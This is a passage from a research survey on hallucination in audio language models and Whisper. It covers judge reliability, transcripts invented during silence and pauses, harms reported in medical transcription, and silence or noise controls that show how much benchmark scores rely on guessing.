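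Part of the gap, however, comes from differing definitions. The annotators applied the rule of Soi and colleagues, which counts only unsupported claims as hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues also count false refusals, so their scorer was partly working as intended. In this comparison, the two definitions gave very different totals for the same answers, and the newer judge applied its own definition well.

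Earlier headline figures are therefore safer to read as error rates. When a model gets 40% of the items in HalluAudio right, the other 60% includes refusals, misread replies and ordinary mistakes along with invented sounds. No correction factor can convert an error rate into a rate of invented sounds for every model, because models differ in how often they refuse. The re-scored samples contain only about 125 answers per model and benchmark, too few to rank the models again with much confidence. They also leave out Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score would probably change a lot because it refused so often.

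### Testing the judge

Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 answers from MISHAP-Bench. The judge agreed with them on 90.1% of the answers (Cohen's kappa 0.797), about 4 points less often than two people agreed with each other. Seth and colleagues report 92.4% for their judge, but it had the simpler task of deciding whether an answer treated one named sound as real.

The 90.1% agreement is probably too favourable. Soi and colleagues used disagreements with the same annotators to revise the rubrics and the judge's instructions, and took the six worked examples from the annotated answers. They compared three versions of the rubrics, which reached 86.4%, 89.3% and 90.1%, and chose the one that agreed best. They do not report a separate test set, so agreement on new answers could be lower.

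The annotators also weren't fully independent of the judge. Their labelling tool let them play the clip but also showed them the description and the rubric. An annotator who reads "Hallucinated if the response counts cat meows" is likely to apply that rule, as the judge does. High agreement therefore shows that the judge applies the rubric as a person would, but it is weaker evidence that the rubric is right.

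The judge and the people agreed on 90.1% of answers, so they differed on about one in ten. Their totals were close, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out, but they may not cancel out within one model or one type of question. A gap of 0.4 points, like the one between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni, is therefore too small to interpret. The 56-point gap between Gemini and MiMo-Audio on absent premises is far too large for the judge's errors to explain.

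A more basic problem is that the judge doesn't receive the recording. Soi and colleagues removed clips with vague descriptions and kept those with descriptions like "A wooden door creaks slowly as it opens". Suppose a question about this clip wrongly assumes that it contains footsteps, and a model replies that it detects only a creaking door and a faint electrical hum, with no footsteps. If the hum is real, the answer is correct, but a judge that checks every claim may call it hallucinated because the description doesn't mention a hum.

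Nobody has measured how often this happens in MISHAP-Bench. It should affect detailed answers most, because each extra detail may mention something the description left out. It should matter less for absent premises, where the main issue is a sound that the question itself names. The model that wrote the questions also had access to the audio, so it could have avoided sounds that were present but undescribed.

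### Checking claims against the audio

Two other projects check claims with FLAM, a model that scores how well a short text matches each moment of a recording. In *TAC*, Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the sounds in a clip with their start and end times. They counted a listed sound as hallucinated if its FLAM score stayed below 0.25 throughout the stated interval. This method can recognise the birds in the motorcycle example even though no annotator wrote them down.

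FLAM makes mistakes too. Kumar and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between its scores and human ratings of 100 samples. A language model that compared the descriptions with human references reached 0.81, so FLAM's access to the audio did not bring its scores closer to the human ratings. FLAM also checks only the interval the audio model gave, so a real bark reported at the wrong time can count as invented.

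The output format also made a large difference, even with the same model and clips. Kumar and colleagues' own captioning model had a rate of 1.3% when it listed keywords, 4.9% with brief descriptions and 8.0% with detailed ones. When they told it to merge repeated sounds only across gaps shorter than 0.1 seconds, instead of 0.25, the rate for brief descriptions rose to 20.2%.

In *Closing the Verification Loop*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of checker. A language model extracted separate claims about sounds from 1,000 long captions in a training set, and an open version of FLAM checked each claim against the audio. FLAM confirmed 94.60% of the 3,985 claims, failed to confirm 3.79% and gave an uncertain result for 1.61%.

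That rate is low, but the procedure checked only about four claims per caption, and captions in the full collection average 492 words. It kept only explicit claims about non-speech events that passed its filters. Much of the rest of a long caption describes things like mood, voices and musical style, which a sound-event detector is poorly suited to check. The captions had also already been through a round of corrections, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions about the audio without seeing the video or its first draft. The rate is therefore for a cleaned dataset, and a model's first attempt would probably do worse.

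### Misleading questions and ordinary requests

MISHAP-Bench's rates don't estimate how often a model hallucinates in everyday use, because every question in it is designed to mislead and most questions people ask are not.

Hallucination rates are much lower for plain descriptions. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, FLAM classified as hallucinated 6.1% of the sounds listed by Gemini 3 Pro, 7.3% of those listed by Qwen3-Omni and 11.6% of those listed by Audio Flamingo 3. These are percentages of sounds, whereas MISHAP-Bench's rates are percentages of whole answers. If Audio Flamingo 3 names two or three sounds per caption and its errors are independent, between 22% and 31% of its captions would contain at least one hallucinated sound (own calculation). *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) reports a rate of 24.4% for the same model's AudioCaps captions, which is consistent with this estimate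 if the rate is a percentage of captions. All these figures for Audio Flamingo 3 are far below its 69.4% on MISHAP-Bench's context questions about environmental sound.

The order of the models changes too. Qwen3-Omni invented fewer sounds than Audio Flamingo 3 in plain descriptions but hallucinated more on those context questions, at 82.2%. Step-Audio 2 mini had a lower rate than Qwen2.5-Omni in *From Attention to Semantics* (19.8% against 41.4%) but a much higher one on the context questions (76.0% against 50.6%). A model that resists misleading questions can evidently still add sounds when the prompt isn't misleading.

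Caption length may explain part of this reversal. Qwen2.5-Omni's captions share far fewer word sequences with the human captions than Step-Audio 2 mini's do, which would happen if they were longer and chattier, and a longer caption has more chances to include an invented sound. To estimate how often these errors occur in everyday use, researchers would need to sample the questions people actually ask about their own recordings and count errors per claim as well as per answer.

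## Words and speakers reported in silence, noise and pauses

A free description of a clip is difficult to check because no reference lists every sound in it. A transcript is easier to check when nobody speaks in the recording. The correct transcript is then empty, even if annotators missed other sounds such as birds or engines, so every word in the output is invented. A program can score this without a reference transcript or a judge.

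Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription errors, is undefined for clips without speech. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero for these clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) instead reports the share of non-speech clips that still yield text.

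The clips have to be free of speech, and sound labels don't guarantee that. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) removed every file whose tags suggested speech or singing. It also excluded all music because the tags didn't reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. Even with speech-free clips, it can be debatable whether an output is a hallucination. Whisper often transcribed animal sounds as imitations such as "woof", which nobody said but which may describe the clip correctly.

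### Why Whisper fills silence with stock phrases

Most of this research concerns Whisper, the speech recogniser whose encoder many audio language models use. Whisper's decoder is a language model that generates the transcript token by token. Silence provides little evidence for "thank you" over any other sentence, so the decoder's language prior largely determines the output. Once the decoder has generated "thanks for", "watching" is a very likely next word. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) likewise notes that generating text token by token amplifies the tendency to hallucinate.

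The best transcript of silence is an empty one, but to produce it the decoder has to end the text before writing a word. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) argues that Whisper is worse at ending the text than at anything else it does.

The phrases appear to come from the training data. Barański and colleagues found outputs such as "subtitles by the amara org community", a subtitle credit that speakers rarely say aloud. They conclude that Whisper learned these lines from video transcripts. If a credit appears on screen while only music plays, a model trained on that video could learn to associate wordless audio with the credit. The phrases also vary by language. Zolkepli lists a Russian line meaning "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

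As a built-in check, Whisper's decoder estimates the probability that a stretch of audio contains no speech, and the standard software discards the text if that probability exceeds 0.6. However, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala point out that the same decoder produces both the text and the probability used to reject it. Zolkepli adds that vLLM, software that many companies use to run models, doesn't offer this check for Whisper.

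### What Whisper wrote for 301,317 recordings

Barański and colleagues ran the large-v3 version of Whisper on 301,317 files without speech. About 84% came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips. The rest were recordings from three other sound collections, plus 9,301 files of artificial noise and silence. They set the language to English, used greedy decoding and counted an output as a hallucination only if it contained letters or numbers. By that rule, Whisper hallucinated on 40.3% of the files.

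"Thank you" made up 24.8% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. The ten most common outputs accounted for half of the total. Whisper produced 41,231 different outputs, and only 1,270 of them appeared more than once. The rest made up about a third of the hallucinations (own calculation).

Hallucination rates varied moderately with the kind of sound, from 31% for environmental and background sounds to 49% for sounds with an ambiguous source. The sound had little influence on the text Whisper produced. When the researchers cut or extended 200 of the recordings to new lengths, at most 31% of the hallucinated texts matched Whisper's output for the original recording.

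Length had a much larger effect on how often Whisper produced text. The table gives the results for those 200 recordings and for spoken sentences with the same sounds added before, after or on both sides.

| Length of the non-speech sound | Sound alone: any text, % | Added to speech: detected hallucinations, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 seconds | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| 20 seconds | 27.4 | 27.8 |
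| 30 seconds | 62.3 | 44.5 |

The middle column shows that very short and very long clips produced text most often, but its exact values may not apply to other recordings. The 200 files are not typical of the whole collection, since 70.5% of them produced text at their original lengths, compared with 40.3% for the collection. In another experiment, about 41% of 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips produced text (own calculation), compared with 11.6% here.

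For the last column, Barański and colleagues used 80 sentences of about ten seconds each that Whisper had transcribed correctly on their own. Because these files contain real words, they counted only looping text and phrases from a list of known hallucinations. They didn't count other invented sentences, so the true rates are probably higher.

Even so, the rate rose from almost nothing with one second of added sound to 44.5% with thirty seconds. It was about the same, at 46.1%, when the noise also played under the words. Whisper's errors therefore came mainly from the stretches without speech, and much less from noise that made the words hard to hear. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, and Barański and colleagues suspect that the extra rules it applies to longer recordings contribute to the increase.

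Pure silence had a similar effect to noise. Whisper hallucinated on 17.1% of the sentences padded with silence and 21.1% of those padded with other sounds. But about two thirds of the detected hallucinations with silence included a phrase from the list, while about 80% of those with other sounds involved loops.

When Whisper kept five candidate sentences and chose the most probable one overall, instead of using greedy decoding, detected hallucinations rose from 19.5% to 28.2%, and the share with phrases from the list doubled. This fits the explanation above, since a wider search for probable text should find stock phrases more often.

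Removing the pauses before transcription removed most of the problem. On a new set of padded sentences, a speech detector called Silero cut detected hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2%. The word error rate fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. (It can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.)

Deleting loops and listed phrases after transcription brought the detected hallucination rate to zero, but this was guaranteed because the researchers used the same list to detect hallucinations. The word error rate was still 17.1%. The list leaves out "thank you", the most common hallucination, because people say it so often that deleting it would remove real speech from transcripts.

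### Why the same model gets such different rates

Zolkepli also tested large-v3 and found much higher rates. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone (the faint background noise of a quiet room), 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds whose labels indicated no voice, and 99.9% of 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice.

The 99.9% is mostly a result of how Zolkepli collected the recordings. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on existing datasets and kept clips where it output words although the detector found no speech, or where it got stuck in a loop, so it would be expected to fail on nearly all of them. The share of clips kept is more informative. It was 54.7% for AudioSet, closer to the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found. The total used to calculate that share includes clips with speech, so the rate among voice-free clips could be higher.

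Decoding settings probably explain part of the remaining difference. Barański and colleagues mostly kept Whisper's defaults, which include the no-speech check. In Zolkepli's test, every non-speech clip produced at least a punctuation mark, which suggests no such check was discarding text. Zolkepli also let the model choose the language. The rule for counting hallucinations matters too. Large-v3's hallucination rate on room tone rises from 61.9% to 100% if a lone full stop counts as one.

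The choice of recordings greatly affects the results, even when the settings stay the same. With the no-speech check on, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that large-v3 produced text for 44.25% of clips in a collection of environmental sounds and 76.08% of clips in a collection of city sounds. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report 86.88% for the same model on another set.

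Clip length could matter just as much. In the test of 200 recordings, lengthening clips from 10 to 30 seconds raised the rate by 50 points. Zolkepli's room-tone clips came in seven durations, and Barański and colleagues used silent files of up to 30 seconds but did not report a separate rate for them. The 61.9% rate comes from only 42 clips, so its margin of error is about 15 points either way. The two studies therefore don't show that Whisper handles silence worse than noise, or that it got worse between 2025 and 2026.

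### Quiet models that delete speech

A program that always returns an empty transcript would get a perfect score on every test of non-speech audio. Zolkepli's benchmark therefore also includes speech. In one part, a text-to-speech program reads aloud stock phrases such as "thank you for watching" in 83 languages, and the score is the share of phrases the model recovers. Another part contains words or sounds repeated a known number of times.

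The developer Mesolitica retrained a version of Whisper for Malay and included non-speech audio in the training. This model wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of the other non-speech sounds. But it produced nothing for 58.0% of the clips with repeated speech and recovered 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

Zolkepli concludes that this model learned to avoid writing text in general, without learning to detect silence. That may be right, but the low recovery score could also come from retraining for Malay, which badly damaged the model's accuracy in other languages. The test phrases cover 83 of those languages. An earlier Malay version from Mesolitica recovered even fewer phrases (31.3%) but still wrote words for 76.0% of the non-speech sounds, so missing real phrases doesn't necessarily mean that a model avoids writing text in general.

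Zolkepli provides better evidence from a controlled experiment, which retrained large-v3 twice under each of 33 settings. Both versions were trained on ordinary speech and on non-speech audio with empty transcripts, and one was also trained on 22,845 synthetic recordings in which a voice actually says the stock phrases. Adding the synthetic recordings reduced invented words on the voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and raised phrase recovery in 32.

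The next table compares some of the resulting models. The first two number columns give the percentage of recordings without voices for which the model wrote words and the percentage of spoken phrases it recovered. The last column gives its word error rate on English audiobooks, also as a percentage.

| Model | Words on voice-free audio | Spoken phrases recovered | English word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
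| large-v3 as released | 99.9 | 69.8 | 3.5 |
| Mesolitica's quietest Malay version | 8.5 | 41.1 | 10.6 |
| Retrained without spoken stock phrases | 15.0 | 51.1 | 4.1 |
| Same settings, with spoken stock phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 | 4.1 |
| Quietest retrained version, without spoken stock phrases | 7.1 | 29.2 | 11.3 |

Zolkepli considers the fourth model the best. It wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips (2.4%) and recovered more spoken phrases than the original model. The third model would have scored better on a test of voice-free audio alone, but it missed nearly half of the phrases.

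However, the fourth model's word error rate is slightly above the 4.0% that Zolkepli treats as the limit for a usable model. Among the versions within that limit, the lowest hallucination rate on voice-free audio was 61.1%. Every retrained version also did worse than the original on a test of 58 languages.

The choice of recordings can't explain much of the improvement. Zolkepli selected voice-free recordings on which large-v3 failed, so almost any change to the model might appear to help, but 28 of the 33 versions trained without the spoken phrases still wrote words for more than 90% of these recordings.

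Why the spoken phrases help is less clear, because adding them also reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, and Zolkepli did not test whether the same amount of other speech would work as well. The test phrases came from the same collection and used the same kinds of synthetic voice as the training phrases, so the gain in recovery may be smaller for real speakers.

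A silence test therefore needs a matching test with speech, just as questions about absent sounds need questions about present ones. Ideally, both tests use the same background. When Zolkepli put two seconds of room tone before and after each spoken phrase, recovery fell from 41.1% to 35.4% for Mesolitica's quietest model but only from 69.8% to 68.5% for large-v3. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that methods that alter Whisper's internal activity can also make it reject real speech, so these methods need both tests too.

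### Audio language models and silent recordings

A prompt to an audio language model can suggest speech that isn't there. In *MECAT*, a benchmark of about 20,000 short clips, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for "a caption describing the speech content in this audio", which works much like a question that presupposes speech. They published the replies for two clips classified as silence.

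Eleven of the fifteen audio language models reported speech in at least one of the two clips, and some quoted it. Step-Audio 2 mini reported the words "Oh no, I'm sorry" in the first clip, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni reported "I'm gonna be a daddy". Audio Flamingo 3 described a man saying "Thank you" near a waterfall in the first clip and a woman saying "Thank you" in the second.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a newer version of Qwen3-Omni correctly reported that neither clip contained speech. The newer Gemini models did worse. Gemini 3 Flash reported a man speaking in the first clip and a man counting in Spanish before a guitar piece in the second. Gemini 3 Pro reported no speech in the first clip but described an urgent, hushed monologue in the second.

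Two clips are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model can handle one silent clip correctly and invent a speaker in the next. An automatic sound classifier labeled the clips as silence, so they may contain some faint sound. That could justify a reply that mentions a rumble or a tone, but hardly one that quotes a sentence.

Some of the invented words ("Thank you", "you" and "I'm sorry") are also among the common outputs that Barański and colleagues collected from Whisper. Whisper's decoder writes these phrases, but audio language models usually use only its encoder, so the overlap needs another explanation. The models may have learned from subtitles similar to Whisper's training data, or from transcripts that Whisper produced. Zolkepli describes several speech recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts, although their developers filtered out many hallucinations first. The overlap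 could also be a coincidence, since there are few examples and the phrases are common in speech.

Ahia, Bartelds and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark, *BLAB*, to test whether models invent speakers in much longer recordings. The models had to count the different voices in a recording. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the recordings with silence or random noise, so the right answer was always zero. Gemini received an hour of silence or noise, and Audio Flamingo 2 and a Phi-4 model from Microsoft received five minutes.

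The models often gave a wrong count and did worse with silence than with noise. Ahia and colleagues show these results only in a chart, without exact figures. They contrast the results with earlier work that found some models fairly robust when noise replaced short clips.

The wording of the question may encourage the error. The model must give "the number of unique voices" as a number only, so it can't explain that nobody speaks. It can answer zero, but that is an unusual answer to such a question. The original recordings have between four and 80 speakers, and the two Gemini models counted them correctly less than 9% of the time. A wrong count for silence may therefore come from a tendency to give a plausible number whatever the recording contains. Asking first whether anybody speaks would help to separate this tendency from false detection of speech.

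In another experiment, Ahia and colleagues placed a 30-second clip with speech inside a long stretch of silence or noise. Here, Gemini's speaker counts were less accurate with noise than with silence, and they were least accurate when the clip was in the middle. A model can report speakers in an empty recording and miss real ones in a long recording, which is another reason to test both.

### Pauses in recordings of real speakers

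People's recordings contain pauses, though they are rarely silent throughout. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They divided nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, averaging ten seconds.

They ran the segments through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in the spring of 2023, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than the human transcript. In one segment, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but one transcript added a description of mixing softened butter in a bowl, and the other added one of dipping sticks in egg wash.

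This procedure found invented passages in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Counting transcripts instead of segments gives 312 out of 26,280, about 1.2% (own calculation), which fits the "roughly 1%" in the paper's summary. Both figures are probably too low, because the procedure misses any hallucination that is the same in both runs. The researchers also left out text in other languages, which Whisper sometimes produced even though they had set the language to English.

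Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. They found violent or sexual content or stereotypes in 19%, invented names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and "false authority", which includes made-up web addresses and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", in 8%. The 38% therefore covers very different degrees of harm. "Thank you for watching!" is easy to spot as an error in a retelling of Cinderella, but Whisper also added a sentence about a man with a knife who killed several people to a remark about an umbrella, and an invention like that could do serious harm in a police record.

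They link the video phrases to reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4. But those reports don't show what OpenAI used to train Whisper itself. The subtitle credits that Barański and colleagues found are better evidence of that.

Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics. Pauses are a plausible reason, since the aphasia segments had no detectable voice for 41% of their duration, compared with 15% for the control group.

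Within each group, however, the difference was small. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were 42.4% non-vocal on average, compared with 40.6% for segments without them. In the control group, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. In a statistical model that also included the speaker's background, raising the non-vocal share from 15% to 41% increased the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, while ten more spoken words increased them by about 75% (own calculations).

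The padding experiment by Barański and colleagues makes the causal link more convincing because it changed only the stretches without speech. It may also explain why the effect in the interviews was modest. One second of added sound caused hardly any detected hallucinations, and ten seconds caused many. In the interviews, even the segments with hallucinations averaged only 5.3 seconds without a voice.

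When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations, and they credit a recent update to Whisper. In a random sample of 250 segments from the whole set, one had a new hallucination. They also tried the 187 segments on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies and found no comparable hallucinations. They had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favors the other services, which might fail on different segments. The same bias affects the results for *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified Whisper that produced no harmful hallucinations on the identified recordings but got stuck in loops on ten of them.

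Zolkepli's more recent search for failures covered different kinds of speech and counted only loops and words written where a detector found no voice. Large-v3 failed in one of these ways on 2.94% of clips from recorded meetings, 0.39% from company conference calls and 0.05% from parliamentary speeches. For podcasts and YouTube videos in the GigaSpeech dataset, the rate was 0.41%, far below AudioSet's 54.7%. GigaSpeech includes only the parts of recordings with speech, which removes many of the pauses where Whisper fails. Tests on such datasets will therefore underestimate the problem for anyone who transcribes whole recordings.

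### Reports from hospitals and other uses

In October 2024, the Associated Press published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation that drew on interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who had seen Whisper invent text. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

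In examples reported by Fortune (2024), Whisper added that people in one recording were Black, which the speaker had not said, and invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics" in another. Developers said such inventions tend to occur during pauses, background sounds or music, which matches the experiments.

According to IT Brew's *Over 40 health systems are using allegedly error prone OpenAI transcription tool* (2024), the investigation found that about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems in the United States used a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. OpenAI advises caution in high-risk settings. These figures indicate how many people might encounter the problem, but not how many medical notes contained invented text.

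A University of Michigan researcher cited in the investigation found made-up text in 80% of the transcripts he inspected, according to Tom's Hardware in *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things*. This is far higher than the 1% from *Careless Whisper*, but the two percentages may count different things. If 1.2% of ten-second segments contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, a recording of about 22 minutes has an 80% chance of containing at least one (own calculation). The figures could therefore agree if the researcher's recordings were about that long, though they may also have been noisier.

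To measure the error rate in medical use, researchers would have to check transcripts against a random sample of complete consultation recordings, including the pauses, and report errors per hour as well as per consultation. Automatic screening can't yet replace listening to the recordings. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested ways of detecting Whisper's hallucinations in real speech. They found that classifiers based on text measures performed worse without a correct transcript to compare against, which a hospital would not normally have.

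## Replacing the recording to see whether the answer changes

Silence and noise can also serve as controls for ordinary questions. A tester asks a question with its recording, then replaces the recording with silence, noise or an unrelated clip and asks again. If the score barely falls, the model got most of its right answers from the text.

Most of these tests use multiple-choice questions, some of which are easy to guess. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMAU, a widely used benchmark of questions about speech, music and other sounds. The question asks for the source of "the moo sound", so a model can choose the cow without the recording.

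### What each replacement controls for

Leaving out the audio isolates the language prior, but it also changes the input format, and a model may reply that the file is missing.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, replaced the recording with silence by setting every value in the sound wave to zero. This kept the input format the same, because the language model still received the usual number of audio vectors. However, silence can change the correct answer to a question. If the question is how many people are speaking, for example, the correct answer becomes zero.

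Noise gives the encoder an actual signal, but a model could mistake a steady hiss for rain or a waterfall. People rarely ask questions about silent files or pure noise, so training probably includes few examples of either. An unrelated clip is a more normal input, so a lower score is less likely to be due to strange audio. However, the clip may contain evidence for one of the wrong options or, by chance, for the right one.

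The choice of replacement can change the result substantially. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested models on animal recordings. On multiple-choice questions about which description fits a recording, Audio Flamingo Next, a successor to Audio Flamingo 3, scored 50.1% with the real recording, 40.2% with no audio and 25.6% with noise. On multiple-choice questions about the number of calls, the same model did better with noise (47.8%) than with the real recording (26.0%), perhaps because noise pushed it towards an option that was often right.

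### Silence is not a neutral input

Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, measured how much irrelevant audio disturbs a model. They attached five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint noise or a clip of everyday sound to text problems that need no audio, such as school arithmetic and science questions. They measured accuracy and counted the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

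Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems both without audio and with silence. But adding silence flipped about 10% of its answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. For this model and Phi-4-Multimodal, silence flipped 9% to 16% of the answers on the arithmetic and science problems, while accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. Noise lowered accuracy by up to 4.4 points. Longer audio, louder noise and more randomness in sampling made the disturbance worse.

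Some of these flips may have little to do with sound. Li, Lin and Lee don't report how many answers would flip after an equally irrelevant change to the text, such as an extra sentence. When they took a majority vote over eight answers, silence flipped only 4.3% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's arithmetic results, so many of the flips probably occurred on problems where any small change could flip the answer.

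Silence is a tolerable control for a benchmark average when the drop in score is large, because a disturbance of two or three points can't explain most of a 20-point drop. Small drops are ambiguous, and so are results for single questions, because silence may happen to flip the answer to a question that doesn't need the recording. The same doubt applies to contrastive decoding when it uses silence to estimate the language prior, as Chang and colleagues do.

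Comparing two replacements with different flaws is a useful check. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mizar* for two very small audio language models, their own Mizar (159 million parameters) and the older Mellow (167 million). On MMAU, Mizar scored 52.9% with the original recordings, 44.7% with silence and 43.7% with unrelated clips of the same broad type. On two other benchmarks, its scores with silence and with unrelated clips differed by at most 0.1 points. Mellow's differed by at most 1.5 points.

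This suggests that most of the loss came from removing the right recording, regardless of what replaced it. But Li, Han and colleagues report only averages, which can hide many flipped answers, as in the arithmetic problems. It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models. A model that relies heavily on its input should do worse with a misleading clip than with silence.

### The noise test in MMAU-Pro

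*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) replaced the recordings in its benchmark of 5,305 questions with noise. Audio Flamingo 3's score fell from 51.7% to 47.2%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fell from 52.2% to 30.6%. Random choice would score 23.4%.

Because guessing alone earns 23.4%, the fair comparison is between the parts of the two scores above that level:

share kept = (score without the recording − chance) / (score with the recording − chance)

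This ratio is 23.8/28.3, or about 84%, for Audio Flamingo 3 and 7.2/28.8, or 25%, for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The two models therefore reached almost the same benchmark score in very different ways.

The next table adds results from Foo and colleagues, who left out the audio and used only the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25.9%. All scores are percentages, and the shares were calculated for this report.

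| Model | Real audio | Noise | Share kept | Real audio (Foo) | No audio (Foo) | Share kept (Foo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.7 | 47.2 | 84 | 52.7 | 44.1 | 68 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 38.7 | 34.9 | 75 | 43.7 | 28.6 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 46.1 | 31.3 | 35 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.2 | 30.6 | 25 | 57.7 | 39.3 | 42 |

Audio Flamingo 3 keeps the largest share of its score in both tests, but Phi-4-Multimodal keeps 75% in one and 15% in the other. Differences in scoring may partly explain this gap. Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues match each multiple-choice reply to the option closest in meaning, so even "I only hear static" is counted as one of the options and is sometimes right by luck. Foo and colleagues look for a stated choice and pass unclear replies to a language model.

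Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues conclude from the drops that all four models use the sound. The two Qwen models clearly do. Audio Flamingo 3's drop of 4.5 points is too large to be sampling error with this many questions, but noise caused about as large a loss for another model on text problems, so the noise test alone can't show that Audio Flamingo 3 uses the recordings. It also lost 8.6 points in the no-audio test, where there was no noise to disturb it, so it does seem to use the recordings, though they add little to its score.

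Their second conclusion, that the questions contain few cues a model could exploit, is much harder to accept. With noise in place of the recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 scored higher than the 46.6% Kimi-Audio got with the real ones. Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues support their conclusion by reporting that text models without audio scored only 16% to 33%. But the lowest score, 16.3% from Qwen2.5-7B, is well below chance, which suggests refusals or unreadable replies. Foo and colleagues got 31.2% from the same model on the multiple-choice questions. They also found that on MMAU-Pro's questions about environmental sound, eight audio language models averaged 44.5% with the recording and 41.6% without it.

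### How much of a benchmark score survives

Foo and colleagues ran all eight models on three benchmarks with and without audio, and report that the models kept 60–72% of their scores when the audio was removed. Those figures are averages for each benchmark and don't subtract chance. On a four-option test, a model that scored 50% with audio and guessed at random without it would score about 25%, and so still keep half its score. The last column of the table corrects for chance (own calculation).

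| Benchmark | With audio, % | Without audio, % | Chance, % | Share of score kept, % | Share above chance kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 65 | 45 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 61 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 25.9 | 72 | 42 |

Even after correcting for chance, the models kept between 29% and 45% of their above-chance score. These shares depend on the estimate of chance. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) puts random-guessing accuracy on MMAR at 29.3%, which would lower the share on MMAR to 18%. In the paper's own test, five models averaged 49.8% on a 1,000-question subset of MMAU when 30 seconds of silence replaced every clip.

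Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two, three, four or five equal parts and asked the question about each part separately. Between 22% and 30% of the questions needed audio, meaning that a model answered correctly with the full clip and wrongly without it. Of these, only 3.0–4.2% needed the whole clip, meaning that the model answered wrongly with every individual part.

That last figure is probably too low. The four ways of cutting the recording produce 14 parts, and a part is treated as enough if the model answers correctly from any one of them. If all 14 count, a model that guessed independently each time among four options would be right at least once on 98% of the questions. With the five-part cut alone, it would still be right at least once on 76% (own calculations).

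The average scores for half clips avoid this problem. On MMAU, half a clip preserved about 93% of the benefit of audio for music, 82% for environmental sound and 65% for speech (own calculations). Short excerpts are therefore often enough, though less often for speech, where the relevant words may be in the other half.

### How models learn to guess

Without audio, most of the eight models scored higher than the text models they came from. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU without audio, compared with 45.5% for its text model. Training on audio questions evidently also teaches a model which answers such questions tend to have.

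Chen, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio extra training on multiple-choice questions. With one method, its MMAU score rose by 14.8 points with real recordings and by 11.2 points with silence. When they used silence throughout training, its score on real recordings still rose by 7.6 points. Part of the improvement came from better formatting, since replies that matched none of the options fell from 17.2% to 7.6%. When they removed the options from the test, the 14.8-point gain fell to 2.3 points.

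In one example, somebody whistles a tune and the model has to name the nursery rhyme. After training, it correctly picked "Mary Had a Little Lamb" from four options, but it gave the same answer when the recording was replaced with silence. Without the options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", with or without the whistling.

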